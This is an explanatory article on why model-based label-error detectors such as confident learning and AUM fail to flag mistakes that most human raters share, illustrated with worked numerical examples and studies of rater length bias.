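# Why model-based label-error detection misses the errors that raters share

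## What is a label-error detector, and what is an error that raters share?

A label-error detector is a procedure that searches a labelled dataset for labels that are probably wrong. Each item in the dataset (such as a photograph, a sentence or a pair of chatbot answers) has a label, usually from a human rater, and developers use such datasets to train and test machine-learning models. Raters make mistakes, and *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, cites an estimate that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio.

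Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is too expensive, so a label-error detector picks out a shorter list of suspect labels for people to check. Detectors do this well when mistakes are scattered through the data, but badly when most raters make the same mistake on the same kind of item, because a model trained on those labels learns the mistake as a pattern.

### Labels and noise

An item's observed label is the one recorded in the dataset, and its true label is the one it should have under the stated criteria. A label error occurs when the two differ. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news reports in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations, one occurrence of "Durban" is labelled as a person, although it refers to the South African city. The example comes from *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022), which surveys the field and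 re-implements 18 detectors.

Researchers call wrong labels in a dataset "label noise" and classify it by what the probability of an error depends on. Random noise affects every item with the same probability. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, a rater's finger might slip on 2% of the digits, whatever they look like. Under class-conditional noise, the probability depends only on the item's true class. Raters might record 5% of all sevens as ones, however neatly the sevens are written. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability depends on features of the item itself. Raters might record a third of sevens without a crossbar as ones but almost never make that mistake with crossed sevens. According to Goswami and colleagues, most early detection work assumed that errors depend only on the class, but interest in instance-dependent noise, which is more realistic, has grown since.

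A shared error is the extreme case of instance-dependent noise, where most raters give the same wrong label to the same recognisable kind of item. If nine in ten raters read an uncrossed seven as a one, nearly every uncrossed seven in the dataset has the label "one", and the few correct labels look like outliers.

### What detectors look for

Some detectors classify each label as correct or wrong, while others rank the labels by how suspicious they are and let the user choose the cut-off. Both kinds need some evidence against a label, and the main families of detectors differ in where they get it.

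The largest family of detectors uses low model confidence. A model trained on part of the data assigns probabilities to the possible labels of the remaining items, and a low probability for the observed label suggests an error. Confident learning, a widely used detector, works this way. A second family treats a label as suspect if the model's loss on it (the penalty for a poor prediction) stays high over many passes through the training data. Ensemble methods train several different models and flag an item when most of them predict something other than the observed label; one such search, in a dataset of relations between named entities, used 49 models. If a dataset keeps every rater's label, disagreement among the raters can also point to doubtful items. Other methods compare each label with the labels of the most similar items. All of these methods depend on a wrong label differing from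 a model's prediction, the labels of similar items or another rater's label.

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 40 labels, of which 30 are wrong. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Both figures would be the same whether the 20 missed errors were a random sample of the 50 or all of one kind.

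Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Experts who check a detector's output typically see only the items it flagged, and Goswami and colleagues point out that such a check can yield precision but not recall. The usual workaround is to corrupt some of a dataset's labels on purpose and count how many the detector finds. But whoever injects the errors also chooses what kind to inject. Klie and colleagues warn that randomly injected errors are often easy to spot because, unlike human annotators' mistakes, they don't depend on the actual label.

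Goswami and colleagues tested four detectors on artificial label errors in images, text, tables and time series. Uniform random noise was among the easiest kinds to detect and instance-dependent noise was among the harder ones, but the gap was modest. On a set of film reviews, the detector that did best overall scored 78.5 under uniform noise and 74.5 under instance-dependent noise, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. The experiment did not reproduce cases where many people agree on the same mistake.

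### The longer answer

Chatbot developers collect many preference labels. To produce one, a rater reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. Suppose the criterion is factual correctness, and one answer is short and correct while the other is twice as long and contains a mistake. The true label is the short answer. If most raters choose the long one, the observed label is wrong, and the label for the next pair of this kind will be wrong too.

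Raters do behave somewhat like this. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, some correct and some with planted errors, in lengths of about 100 or about 50 words. They asked 377 crowd workers to compare the answers in pairs, then converted the choices into Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more wins. Long answers with several major factual errors reached 1025, while short correct answers reached 970. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the erroneous answer an expected score of about 58% against the correct one, counting a tie as half a win. Twenty expert annotators rated the long erroneous answers below the short correct ones (892 against 1029), but they too rated long answers with one minor error, at 1137, above short answers with none. Wu and Aji conclude that human judges generally do not check facts thoroughly unless an error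 is glaring.

A score of 58% shows a preference but not a consensus, and the ratings summarise comparisons among all twelve kinds of answer rather than head-to-head choices between these two. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *JudgmentBench*. They asked practising attorneys to compare legal documents that a language model had produced at three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker document of each pair at greater length and gave the pairs back to the attorneys who had judged them before. Across 300 such judgements by 12 attorneys, the share that favoured the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, and a majority now chose the document designed to be worse. Yang and colleagues caution that the cause is uncertain, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis and rewriting it may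 have changed its quality in other ways.

Raters' bias towards longer responses varies in size. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, reports only a slight human bias. It grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer responses are over-represented among those chosen in preference datasets. Reward models, which developers train on preference labels to score responses, can then learn length as a proxy for quality.

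In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between chatbot answers, and again found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. For about 5,160 of these comparisons, the same clinician had also rated both answers for accuracy. By those ratings, the chosen answer was strictly less accurate in only 2.1% of cases and no more accurate in 39.0%. So clinicians seldom chose an answer they thought less accurate, and length may have worked mostly as a tie-breaker between answers they thought equally accurate. This comparison cannot detect mistakes that the clinician never noticed, because the accuracy ratings would miss them too.

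### Why averaging leaves it in place

The ordinary remedy for unreliable raters is to collect several labels for each item and take the average or the majority. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research and psychology that makes clear which errors this removes. They write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

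Here μⱼ is the true label. The item part, βⱼ, is the error caused by the item, such as when a photograph is blurred or a sentence is ambiguous. The annotator part, ρᵢ, covers lasting differences between people. For example, a rater without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. The occasion part, σᵢⱼₜ, covers tiredness and distraction, which can lead the same person to label the same claim correctly one day and wrongly the next.

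Now let n raters label item j once each, and take the mean:

Ȳⱼ = μⱼ + βⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ + (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢⱼ

If the annotator and occasion parts are independent across raters and have mean zero, the variance of their averages shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so both averages approach zero as raters are added. The item part βⱼ is the same in every label of the item, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the mean label approaches μⱼ + βⱼ instead of μⱼ. The labels alone don't determine μⱼ and βⱼ separately, because a true value of 3 with an item error of 1 produces the same data as a true value of 4 with no item error.

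When nearly all raters prefer long answers, that preference belongs to the item part, even though it sounds like a fault in the raters. The annotator part records only how raters differ from one another across all the items they label. The shared preference causes errors only on pairs where the longer answer contains the mistake, and it adds the same error to every rater's label for such a pair.

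Most labels are categories, not quantities, so Chew and colleagues treat the sum as an underlying propensity to give the correct label and use a standard curve to convert it into a probability. When the item part pushes that probability below one half, a majority vote becomes more likely to be wrong as the panel grows. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. With 25 raters, it is wrong 85% of the time.

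Chew and colleagues also fitted the model to real data: 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They treated the consensus label as the truth and found that errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30) or occasions (0.22). This is good evidence that the item part exists. But we can learn little from it about how common shared errors are, because a mistake that all four annotators made would have become the consensus, and the model would have counted it as correct. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that high agreement among expert graders may only mean that they have converged on surface cues loosely connected with quality.

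### When a common judgement is the right label

A judgement that most raters share counts as an error only under a stated criterion. Klie and colleagues call a label incorrect only if the item has a unique true label and the dataset records a different one. Some items have no unique true label. In "They were visiting relatives", "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, and neither label is a mistake.

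For subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a remark is offensive, Chew and colleagues replace the single true label μⱼ with a separate one for each rater, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that rater's stable way of reading the item. An error is then a label that doesn't match what the rater actually thinks. They applied this definition to the same sentence pairs by counting a label as wrong if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The variation between items fell almost to zero (0.05), while the variation between annotators rose to 1.19, and they concluded that individual truths described this dataset better than a single shared one. If that holds even for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to a question of logic, then each task needs to be checked for whether it has one true label.

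Whether a label is an error depends on the question it is meant to answer. In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants made 400 choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and preferred the false answer in 273 cases (68.25%). Those 273 choices are wrong as labels for truthfulness but correct as a record of what the participants preferred. A preference for the longer answer raises the same difficulty, and Wu and Aji note that their own scoring criteria included the level of detail, which often goes with length. On questions of taste, such as how detailed or formal an answer should be, a preference shared by nearly all raters may be the true label, in which case a detector that doesn't flag it hasn't missed an error.

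## How does confident learning find wrong labels?

Confident learning trains a model on a dataset's own labels. It then flags an item when the model gives a class other than the item's label at least as much probability as it gives that class, on average, for items labeled with it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in *Confident Learning*, proved that it finds every error under certain conditions, and released it as a free software package called cleanlab. The method takes the observed labels and a predicted probability of every class for every item. It doesn't need any labels known to be correct, and the probabilities can come from any kind of classifier.

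### The algorithm

The first step is to obtain out-of-sample probabilities, which means that each item's prediction must come from a model that didn't train on that item. A large neural network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones, and would then give those wrong labels a high probability. Northcutt and colleagues prevented this with cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, trained a model on three of them, predicted the labels of the fourth, and repeated the process until every part had a turn. The model can't memorise the labels in the part it predicts, but it can still learn a mistake that recurs in the three parts it trains on.

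The second step sets a threshold for each class:

tⱼ = the mean of p̂ⱼ(x) over all items x with the observed label j

Here p̂ⱼ(x) is the model's probability that item x has label j. If the model usually assigns high probabilities to "cat" for items labeled "cat" but low probabilities to "lynx" for items labeled "lynx", the threshold will be high for cats and low for lynxes.

The third step fills in a table of counts called the confident joint, with a row for each observed label and a column for each possible true class. For each item, the algorithm finds the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold and picks the most probable of them. If the item has label i and the algorithm picks class j, it adds one to the count in row i, column j. If no class reaches its threshold, the algorithm leaves the item out. Items counted on the diagonal appear to have correct labels, and those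 counted off it are suspected label errors.

The slides for MIT's *Label Errors* (2024), a lecture on the method, show this with eight pictures of animals. The thresholds are 0.7 for cows, 0.7 for foxes and 0.9 for dogs. One picture labelled "cow" has a probability of 0.3 for cow and 0.7 for fox, so the algorithm counts it in row "cow", column "fox", and flags it as a possible label error. Another, labelled "dog", has a probability of 0.5 for dog and reaches none of the thresholds. The algorithm doesn't count it, and the slides mark it as possibly belonging to none of the three classes.

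The fourth step estimates how many labels are wrong. Because some items are missing from the table, the algorithm first scales each row so that it sums to the number of items with that row's label. It then divides every cell by the total number of items in the dataset. The off-diagonal cells sum to the estimated error rate, and multiplying that rate by the total number of items gives the estimated number of errors.

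The last step is to list the suspect labels. The simplest method is to flag every item that fell off the diagonal. The alternative is to rank the items by how suspicious their labels are and flag the top ones, up to the estimated number of errors. The ranking score can be self-confidence, which is the probability of the observed label, or the normalised margin, which is that probability minus the highest probability of any other class. For both scores, lower means more suspicious.

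### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a dataset has 500 items in class A and 500 in class B, and 10% of the labels in each class flip at random. Of the 500 items labelled A, 450 belong to A and 50 to B, and the reverse holds for the items labelled B.

A model trained on these labels can't predict which ones flipped, because the flips have nothing to do with the items' features. The most it can learn is that 90% of the items that look like A have the label A. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels, therefore gives 0.9 to an item's true class and 0.1 to the other class, whichever label the item has. The threshold for A is

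t_A = (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.82

and the threshold for B is the same. Each of the 50 items that belong to B but have the label A gets a probability of 0.9 for B, which is above 0.82, and 0.1 for A, which is below it. The confident joint is:

| Observed label | Counted as A | Counted as B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 450 |

The algorithm flags all 100 errors and no correct labels, and it correctly estimates the error rate as 100/1,000, or 10%. The evidence against the 50 wrong "A" labels comes from the 450 correctly labelled B items, which resemble the 50 mislabelled items.

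### What the method assumes

Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, or in symbols, p(observed label | true class, item) = p(observed label | true class).

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If a model gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for "cow", raters may mislabel 40% of cows, or the model may be unsure what the picture shows. According to MIT's lecture, the probability alone can't separate label noise from model error. Under class-conditional noise, every cow has the same chance of being mislabeled, so the algorithm can estimate that chance from the whole class.

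Northcutt and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for many datasets. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". This is a good reason to think that errors depend on the class. But the assumption also implies that a leopard half hidden in a tree is no more likely to be mislabelled than one standing in the open, and the example gives no evidence for that. The lecture does not cover instance-dependent noise, on the grounds that it requires many assumptions about the data.

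The first theorem in the 2019 paper gives sufficient conditions for the confident joint to sort every item correctly. Besides class-conditional noise, it requires:

- Ideal probabilities: for every item, the model's probability of each label equals the rate at which items of the same true class receive that label.
- Each class's own items receive its label more often than the items of any other class do.
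- The items of each class receive the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

The proof turns on the value of the threshold. With ideal probabilities, it equals

tⱼ = Σᵢ p(label j | true class i) × p(true class i | label j)

This threshold is a weighted average of the rates at which items of each true class receive the label j. In the 1,000-item example, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Under the second condition, class j itself has the highest of these rates. An ideal model assigns that rate as the probability of j to every item that truly belongs to j. An average can't exceed its highest value, so all of those items reach the threshold. If an item also reaches another class's threshold, its true class has the higher probability under the third condition, so the algorithm picks the true class.

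Ideal probabilities are hard to achieve because the model must recognise the true class of every item without having seen any labels known to be true. It has a chance of doing so only if the errors are unrelated to the features it learns from.

### Why imperfect probabilities often suffice

Real models don't produce ideal probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident about some classes. But the confident joint depends only on whether each probability is above or below its threshold. The thresholds are averages of the model's probabilities, so they move when the model overrates or underrates a whole class.

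Suppose the model in the example overrates class A, giving it a probability of 0.95 for items that belong to A and 0.55 for items that belong to B. The threshold for A rises to 0.91 and the threshold for B falls to 0.41. Items that belong to B now get a probability of only 0.45 for B, but this is still above the threshold, so confident learning flags the same 100 errors as before. A simpler detector flags every item whose most probable class differs from its label. This detector would flag all 500 items labelled B, of which only 50 are errors, because the most probable class is A for all 1,000 items. It would also miss the 50 errors among the items labelled A.

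Northcutt and colleagues prove that the confident joint stays exact when a model stretches or shifts all the probabilities of a class in this way, as long as no item reaches two thresholds. The proof doesn't cover every method of choosing which labels to flag. With the same skewed probabilities, the 100 items with the lowest normalised margins would include 50 with wrong labels and 50 with correct ones. Ranking the items by self-confidence within each observed label would again find all 100 errors.

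A second theorem allows every probability to have a different error. It holds for large datasets if the errors in each class are spread evenly around their mean and none is large enough to move a probability across its threshold. In an example from the slides for MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), the ideal probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, so the model's estimate can be 33% too low and the item will still count towards the correct class. In the 1,000-item example, the threshold is 0.82, so an estimate for the same ideal probability can be only about 9% too low.

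*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes two ways in which larger errors in the model's probabilities make the method fail. Suppose an item has the observed label i and the true class j. If the model's probability for j is too low to reach the threshold tⱼ, the item doesn't enter the cell where it belongs. If the probability for some other class k is too high and reaches tₖ, the item can end up in the wrong cell. A wrong label then looks correct if k is the observed label, and a label that was already correct is flagged as an error. The paper suggests that such a false alarm may have occurred with a photograph cropped to show only part of an old sewing machine. Confident learning flagged the photograph, but human reviewers confirmed its label.

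Confident learning can sometimes recover from the first kind of failure. Suppose the model in the original example gives the true class a probability of 1.0 for half of the items and 0.8 for the other half, instead of 0.9 for all of them. The threshold is still 0.82, so the items at 0.8 drop out of the table, including 50 of the 100 errors. But correct labels drop out in the same proportion, so scaling the rows brings the estimated error rate back to 10%. The algorithm then flags the 100 items with the lowest margins, which are exactly the wrong labels. This works because the model's confidence in the true class doesn't depend on whether the label is wrong.

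### Why a high error rate alone doesn't defeat it

Confident learning can work even when most of the labels in a class are wrong. Northcutt, Wu and Chuang (2017), in *Learning with Confident Examples*, analysed the two-class case in an earlier version of the method. Let ρ₁ be the share of positive items with the label "negative", and ρ₀ the share of negative items with the label "positive". An ideal model gives the label "positive" a probability of 1 − ρ₁ for items that are truly positive and ρ₀ for items that are truly negative. The positive items score higher if 1 − ρ₁ > ρ₀, which is the same as

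ρ₁ + ρ₀ < 1

The thresholds are averages of the two scores, so they fall between them and separate the classes.

For example, suppose that a dataset has 500 truly positive and 500 truly negative items, and that 60% of the positives and 30% of the negatives have the wrong label, so the rates sum to 0.9. An ideal model gives "positive" a probability of 0.4 for the positive items and 0.3 for the negative ones, which makes "negative" the more likely label for every item. But the threshold for "positive" is about 0.36, and only the positive items reach it. The threshold for "negative" is about 0.65, and only the negative items reach it, with a probability of 0.7 compared with 0.6 for the positive items, so confident learning finds all 450 errors.

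If both rates were 60%, they would sum to 1.2 and the scores would be reversed, at 0.4 for positive items and 0.6 for negative ones. The algorithm would then flag all 400 correct labels and accept all 600 wrong ones. The labels alone would not reveal the reversal, because a dataset with 40% errors and the class names swapped would look the same. If the rates sum to exactly one, positive and negative items receive the label "positive" equally often, so the labels carry no information about the true class.

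High error rates do make the method more sensitive to model error. The two scores differ by 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀, which is 0.8 in the original example but only 0.1 when the rates are 60% and 30%, so a model that was off by 0.05 could put items on the wrong side of a threshold.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the 2017 method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training classifiers to tell one digit from all the others. They mislabelled half of the positive items, and enough negatives as positive that half of all positive labels were wrong too. After they removed the suspected errors and trained on the remaining items, the average error rate across the ten digits was only 0.46%. The noise was less extreme than it may seem, because each digit makes up only about a tenth of the dataset. Only about 6% of all negatives were therefore mislabelled, and the mislabelling rates for positives and negatives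 sum to roughly 0.56.

The condition applies to whole classes. If raters mislabel only 5% of class A, the rates can easily sum to less than one, even when that 5% includes nearly every item of one recognisable kind. But such errors depend on the item, not just its class, so the proofs don't apply to them.

### Results on injected errors

For their main test, Northcutt and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and lorries. They drew up a random table of error rates between the classes, changed 20% or 40% of the 50,000 training labels accordingly, and ran the detector with a neural network called ResNet-50. The following figures are for suspects taken directly from the confident joint, with the errors spread over all pairs of classes:

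| Share of wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 86% |
| 40% | 78% | 91% |

At the lower rate, 10,000 labels were wrong. The detector found about 8,600 of them but also flagged about 4,200 correct labels. Choosing which labels to flag by self-confidence within each class raised recall to 96% and lowered precision slightly, to 64%.

Removing the suspects before training raised accuracy on a clean test set from 78.4% to 91.1% when 20% of labels were wrong, and from 60.2% to 86.7% when 40% were wrong. With 70% wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. The theorem doesn't rule out success at that rate, since with ten classes the correct label can still be the most common one. The more likely problem is that a model trained on such labels is too inaccurate to meet the theorem's condition on its probabilities.

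These results show that the algorithm works even with an imperfect model when its assumption about the noise is true. The experiments didn't test that assumption, because the researchers injected the errors by class, without regard to what each photograph showed.

Precision was higher in more recent tests. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 92% to 97% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong, on several versions of CIFAR-10 with either injected errors or human labelling mistakes. The method's estimates of the error rate ranged from 70% to 101% of the true rate. In a harder setting with a true error rate of 19.7%, precision fell to 76%, and the method estimated a rate of 22.9% because it also flagged correct labels. Results can be much worse on other data. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, confident learning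 estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of labels were wrong, while human reviewers found 11.8% wrong or doubtful.

### Loss and margin use the same evidence

Many detectors rank items by their loss. A classifier's usual loss on an item is −log p, where p is the model's predicted probability of the observed label. The loss rises as p falls, so ranking by loss and ranking by self-confidence put the items in the same order if both scores come from the same predictions. In the 1,000-item example, each wrong label has a loss of about 2.30 and each correct label a loss of about 0.11.

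According to MIT's lecture, sorting by loss gives no cut-off because the user doesn't know how many errors to expect. Confident learning estimates that number, but it uses the same evidence against any particular label as sorting by loss does. The two methods can still give different results when their scores come from different predictions or measure loss differently. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that, on datasets where annotators mark the objects in a picture, loss was useful but less reliable than ranking directly by confidence in most settings.

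Other detectors follow the model while it trains. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) introduced a widely used one, known as AUM. A classifier computes a raw score, z, for each class before it converts the scores into probabilities. After each pass t through the training data, AUM records the margin

Mₜ = z(observed label) − the highest z of any other class

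and then averages the margins over all T passes:

AUM = (1/T) Σₜ Mₜ

Suppose a picture of a dog has the label "cat". The model learns from the correctly labelled dogs in the dataset to give this picture a high score for "dog", while the picture's own label pushes up the score for "cat". The model may eventually memorise the wrong label, but until then the margin is small or negative, which lowers the average. To find a cut-off, the method adds fake samples that behave like mislabelled data during training, and treats any item with a similar or lower AUM as an error.

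A related score averages the probability of the observed label, instead of the margin, over training. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) applies this score to models built from many decision trees, averaging over successive trees instead of passes through the data.

AUM is similar to confident learning, though it needs only one training run and no held-out data. Cross-validation is optional in confident learning, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), and both methods rely on models trained on the mislabelled data, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out. Both look for a conflict between an item's label and the pattern the model has learned from the other labels. A wrong label that fits the pattern has a low loss and a high margin, just as a correct label does.

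## Why does a model trained on shared errors fail to flag them?

A classifier learns to predict the labels that raters gave, and when most raters share a mistake, the wrong label is as easy to predict as a correct one. Detectors that look for improbable labels therefore miss it. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, a study of ratings for search results, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) note that systematic errors can go unnoticed because the model's prediction and the annotator's label agree even though both are wrong.

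### What training estimates

Suppose that 100 items in a dataset look alike to the model, and that raters labelled 90 of them A and 10 of them B. If the model gives A a probability of q for each of these items, its total loss on them is

−90 log q − 10 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9. The true labels don't appear in this sum. Training leads to 0.9 if the items belong to A and 10 labels are slips, and it leads to 0.9 if the items belong to B and 90 labels repeat the same mistake.

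Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give the general formula for two classes. Let η(x) be the probability that item x truly belongs to the positive class. Let ρ₊(x) be the probability that raters label it negative if it is positive, and ρ₋(x) the probability that they label it positive if it is negative. The probability that x has the observed label "positive" is then

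η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x) (1 − η(x))

A well-trained model estimates η̃(x), not η(x). Confident learning depends on a gap in η̃ between truly positive and truly negative items, and under instance-dependent noise this gap can vanish. With 10% random noise, an ordinary positive item has η̃ = 0.9 and an ordinary negative item has η̃ = 0.1. But a positive item of a kind that raters mislabel 90% of the time also has η̃ = 0.1, so the model's predicted probability can't distinguish it from an ordinary negative item.

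Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem. If a dataset contains 100 items with the same wrong label and the user randomly splits it into four parts, each part will hold about 25 of them. While one part is held out, the model trains on the other 75 or so, which have the same mistake, and applies what it learned to the 25. Collecting more data of the same kind only gives the model more examples of the mistake.

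### The 1,000 items again

In the earlier example, 500 items belonged to class A and 500 to class B, and 10% of the labels in each class flipped at random. Now suppose that 100 of the B items share a recognisable feature and that raters label all 100 as A. The other 900 labels still have 10% random noise. Of the 590 items now labelled A, 450 have correct labels, 40 have random errors and 100 have the shared error. Of the 410 items labelled B, 360 have correct labels and 50 have random errors.

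A calibrated model that recognises the feature gives these 100 items a probability of 1.0 for A. It gives every other item a probability of 0.9 for its true class, as before. The thresholds are

t_A = (450 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 + 100 × 1.0) / 590 ≈ 0.86

t_B = (360 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 410 ≈ 0.80

The 90 items with random errors still have a probability of 0.9 for their true class, which is above both thresholds, so confident learning flags all of them. The 100 items with the shared error reach the threshold for A, which is also their label, so the algorithm counts them as correct:

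| Observed label | Counted as A | Counted as B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 550 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 360 |

The estimated error rate is 90/1,000, or 9%, but the true rate is 19%. Precision is 100% and recall is 47%. Someone who checked the flagged labels would find that all of them were wrong, and would have no sign that another 100 errors remained.

Ranking the labels doesn't help either. The shared errors have a self-confidence of 1.0 and a loss of zero, compared with a loss of about 0.11 for the correct labels on ordinary items. Someone who checked the most suspicious labels first would reach the shared errors only after checking the other 900.

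### When a few of the labels are right

Raters seldom agree completely. Suppose they mislabel 90 of the 100 unusual items as A and correctly label the other 10 as B. The model gives all 100 items a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The thresholds are about 0.84 for A and 0.79 for B, so the algorithm assigns all 100 items to A. It flags the 10 correct labels and none of the 90 wrong ones.

The result depends on how often raters mislabel the unusual items:

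| Unusual items mislabelled | Wrong labels flagged among them | Correct labels flagged among them | Estimated error rate, whole dataset | True error rate, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 90 of 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 19% |

The true error rate almost doubles down the table, but the estimate hardly moves.

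Whether the detector finds the errors depends on the share r of unusual items that raters mislabel. The model gives each unusual item a probability of 1 − r for B. Including these items in the average for B moves it towards 1 − r but never past it, so they reach the threshold for B only if 1 − r is at least 0.80, the average for the ordinary items labelled B. Likewise, they reach the threshold for A only if r is at least 0.83. The detector therefore finds the errors when raters mislabel fewer than about 20% of the unusual items, and flags the correct labels instead when they mislabel more than about 83%. Between those values, it leaves the unusual items out of the count. These cut-offs depend on the level of random noise.

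The middle range matters because real biases are often weaker than 83%. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, attorneys chose the weaker legal document a little over half the time once it was longer. At that rate, confident learning would leave such items out of its table in this example. A ranking by self-confidence would treat the correct labels as slightly more suspect than the wrong ones, because the correct label is less probable whenever the error rate is above 50%.

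Acting on the flags can also hide the problem. Suppose the user changes every flagged label in the case where raters mislabelled 90 of the 100 unusual items. This fixes the 90 random errors but also changes the 10 correct labels on unusual items, so every unusual item now has the wrong label. The total number of errors falls from 180 to 100. A retrained model can then predict every label in the dataset with certainty, and confident learning estimates an error rate of zero when the true rate is 10%.

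### Whether neural networks learn this way

The calculations assume that the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs among similar items. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks for images behave like that by comparing them with a much simpler method, K-nearest neighbours. This method finds the K training items most similar to a new item and predicts the most common label among them.

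When Drory and colleagues replaced a share γ of the labels with labels drawn at random from L classes, the network's output for the true class peaked near 1 − γ + γ/L, which is the share of similar training items that still had the correct label. With 30% noise and ten classes, that is 0.73. This noise did little harm because the correct label was still the most common one among similar items. Accuracy fell noticeably only when the noise approached 90%. When each class could be mislabeled as only one other class, accuracy held until about 50% noise, when the wrong label became more common than the correct one.

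Their other kind of noise resembles a shared error. Their example is an annotator who consistently labels poodles as cats. To imitate this, they divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a network trained with 20% of labels wrong at random still reached nearly 100% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. When the same share of errors was concentrated in clusters, accuracy fell to about 80%, because the network had learned the mistake and repeated it on new images of the same kind.

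This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though the researchers measured accuracy, not a detector's performance. They also made the errors easy to learn, because they formed the clusters from the internal features of a network trained on correct labels, so another network could readily recognise each cluster, and they flipped every label in it. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) gives a theoretical analysis in which even a few errors can reduce accuracy if they lie where they can move the boundary between two classes.

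Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, found a similar result for a different task, outlining brain tumours on MRI scans. They altered the outlines in the training data and scored the trained networks by how well the predicted tumour areas overlapped with the original outlines. Distorting every outline at random lowered the score by only 4% to 6%, even when the distortions were unrealistically large. Moving every outline by the same 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of the four networks. Random distortions still average out to the original outline, but after a constant shift the annotations contain no trace of the correct position.

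The fourth network lost only 27% at 30 pixels. It was also trained to turn scans with tumours into healthy-looking scans and the reverse, a task that didn't use the outlines. To do this, the network had to learn from the images themselves where the tumours were.

### Why the labels alone can't settle it

A better model or detector would not remove the difficulty. Two datasets could have the same 1,000 items and the same observed labels, but differ in the true labels of 100 unusual items. In one dataset, these items belong to B and raters mislabelled them all as A. In the other, they belong to A and the labels are correct. A detector that receives only the items and the observed labels gets the same input in both cases, so it must flag the same labels.

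A detector that makes some random choices must still flag each item with the same probability in both cases. If f is that probability for one of the unusual items, the detector misses an error with probability 1 − f when the item belongs to B and raises a false alarm with probability f when it belongs to A. The two probabilities sum to one, so the detector does no better on these items than a coin toss. This holds for any detector and any amount of data, as long as both explanations remain possible.

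Im and Grigas prove a version of this argument for classifiers. Their proof uses three kinds of item, a, b and c. Items of kind a are always positive and items of kind c are always negative, which gives the learner clear examples of both classes. The two possible worlds differ only at b. With a noise level of 0.5, for example, they work as follows:

- In one world, two thirds of b items are positive. Raters mislabel a quarter of those positives and none of the negatives, so half of all b items have the label "positive".
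- In the other world, one third of b items are positive. Raters mislabel a quarter of the negatives and none of the positives, so again half of all b items have the label "positive".

The best prediction for b is "positive" in the first world and "negative" in the second, but the observed labels have the same distribution in both, so no method can determine from them which prediction is right. Im and Grigas show that for any learning method, there is a case in which the average error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at least ρ/16, where ρ is an upper limit on ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x). When ρ is 0.5, that is about 3 percentage points, however large the dataset is.

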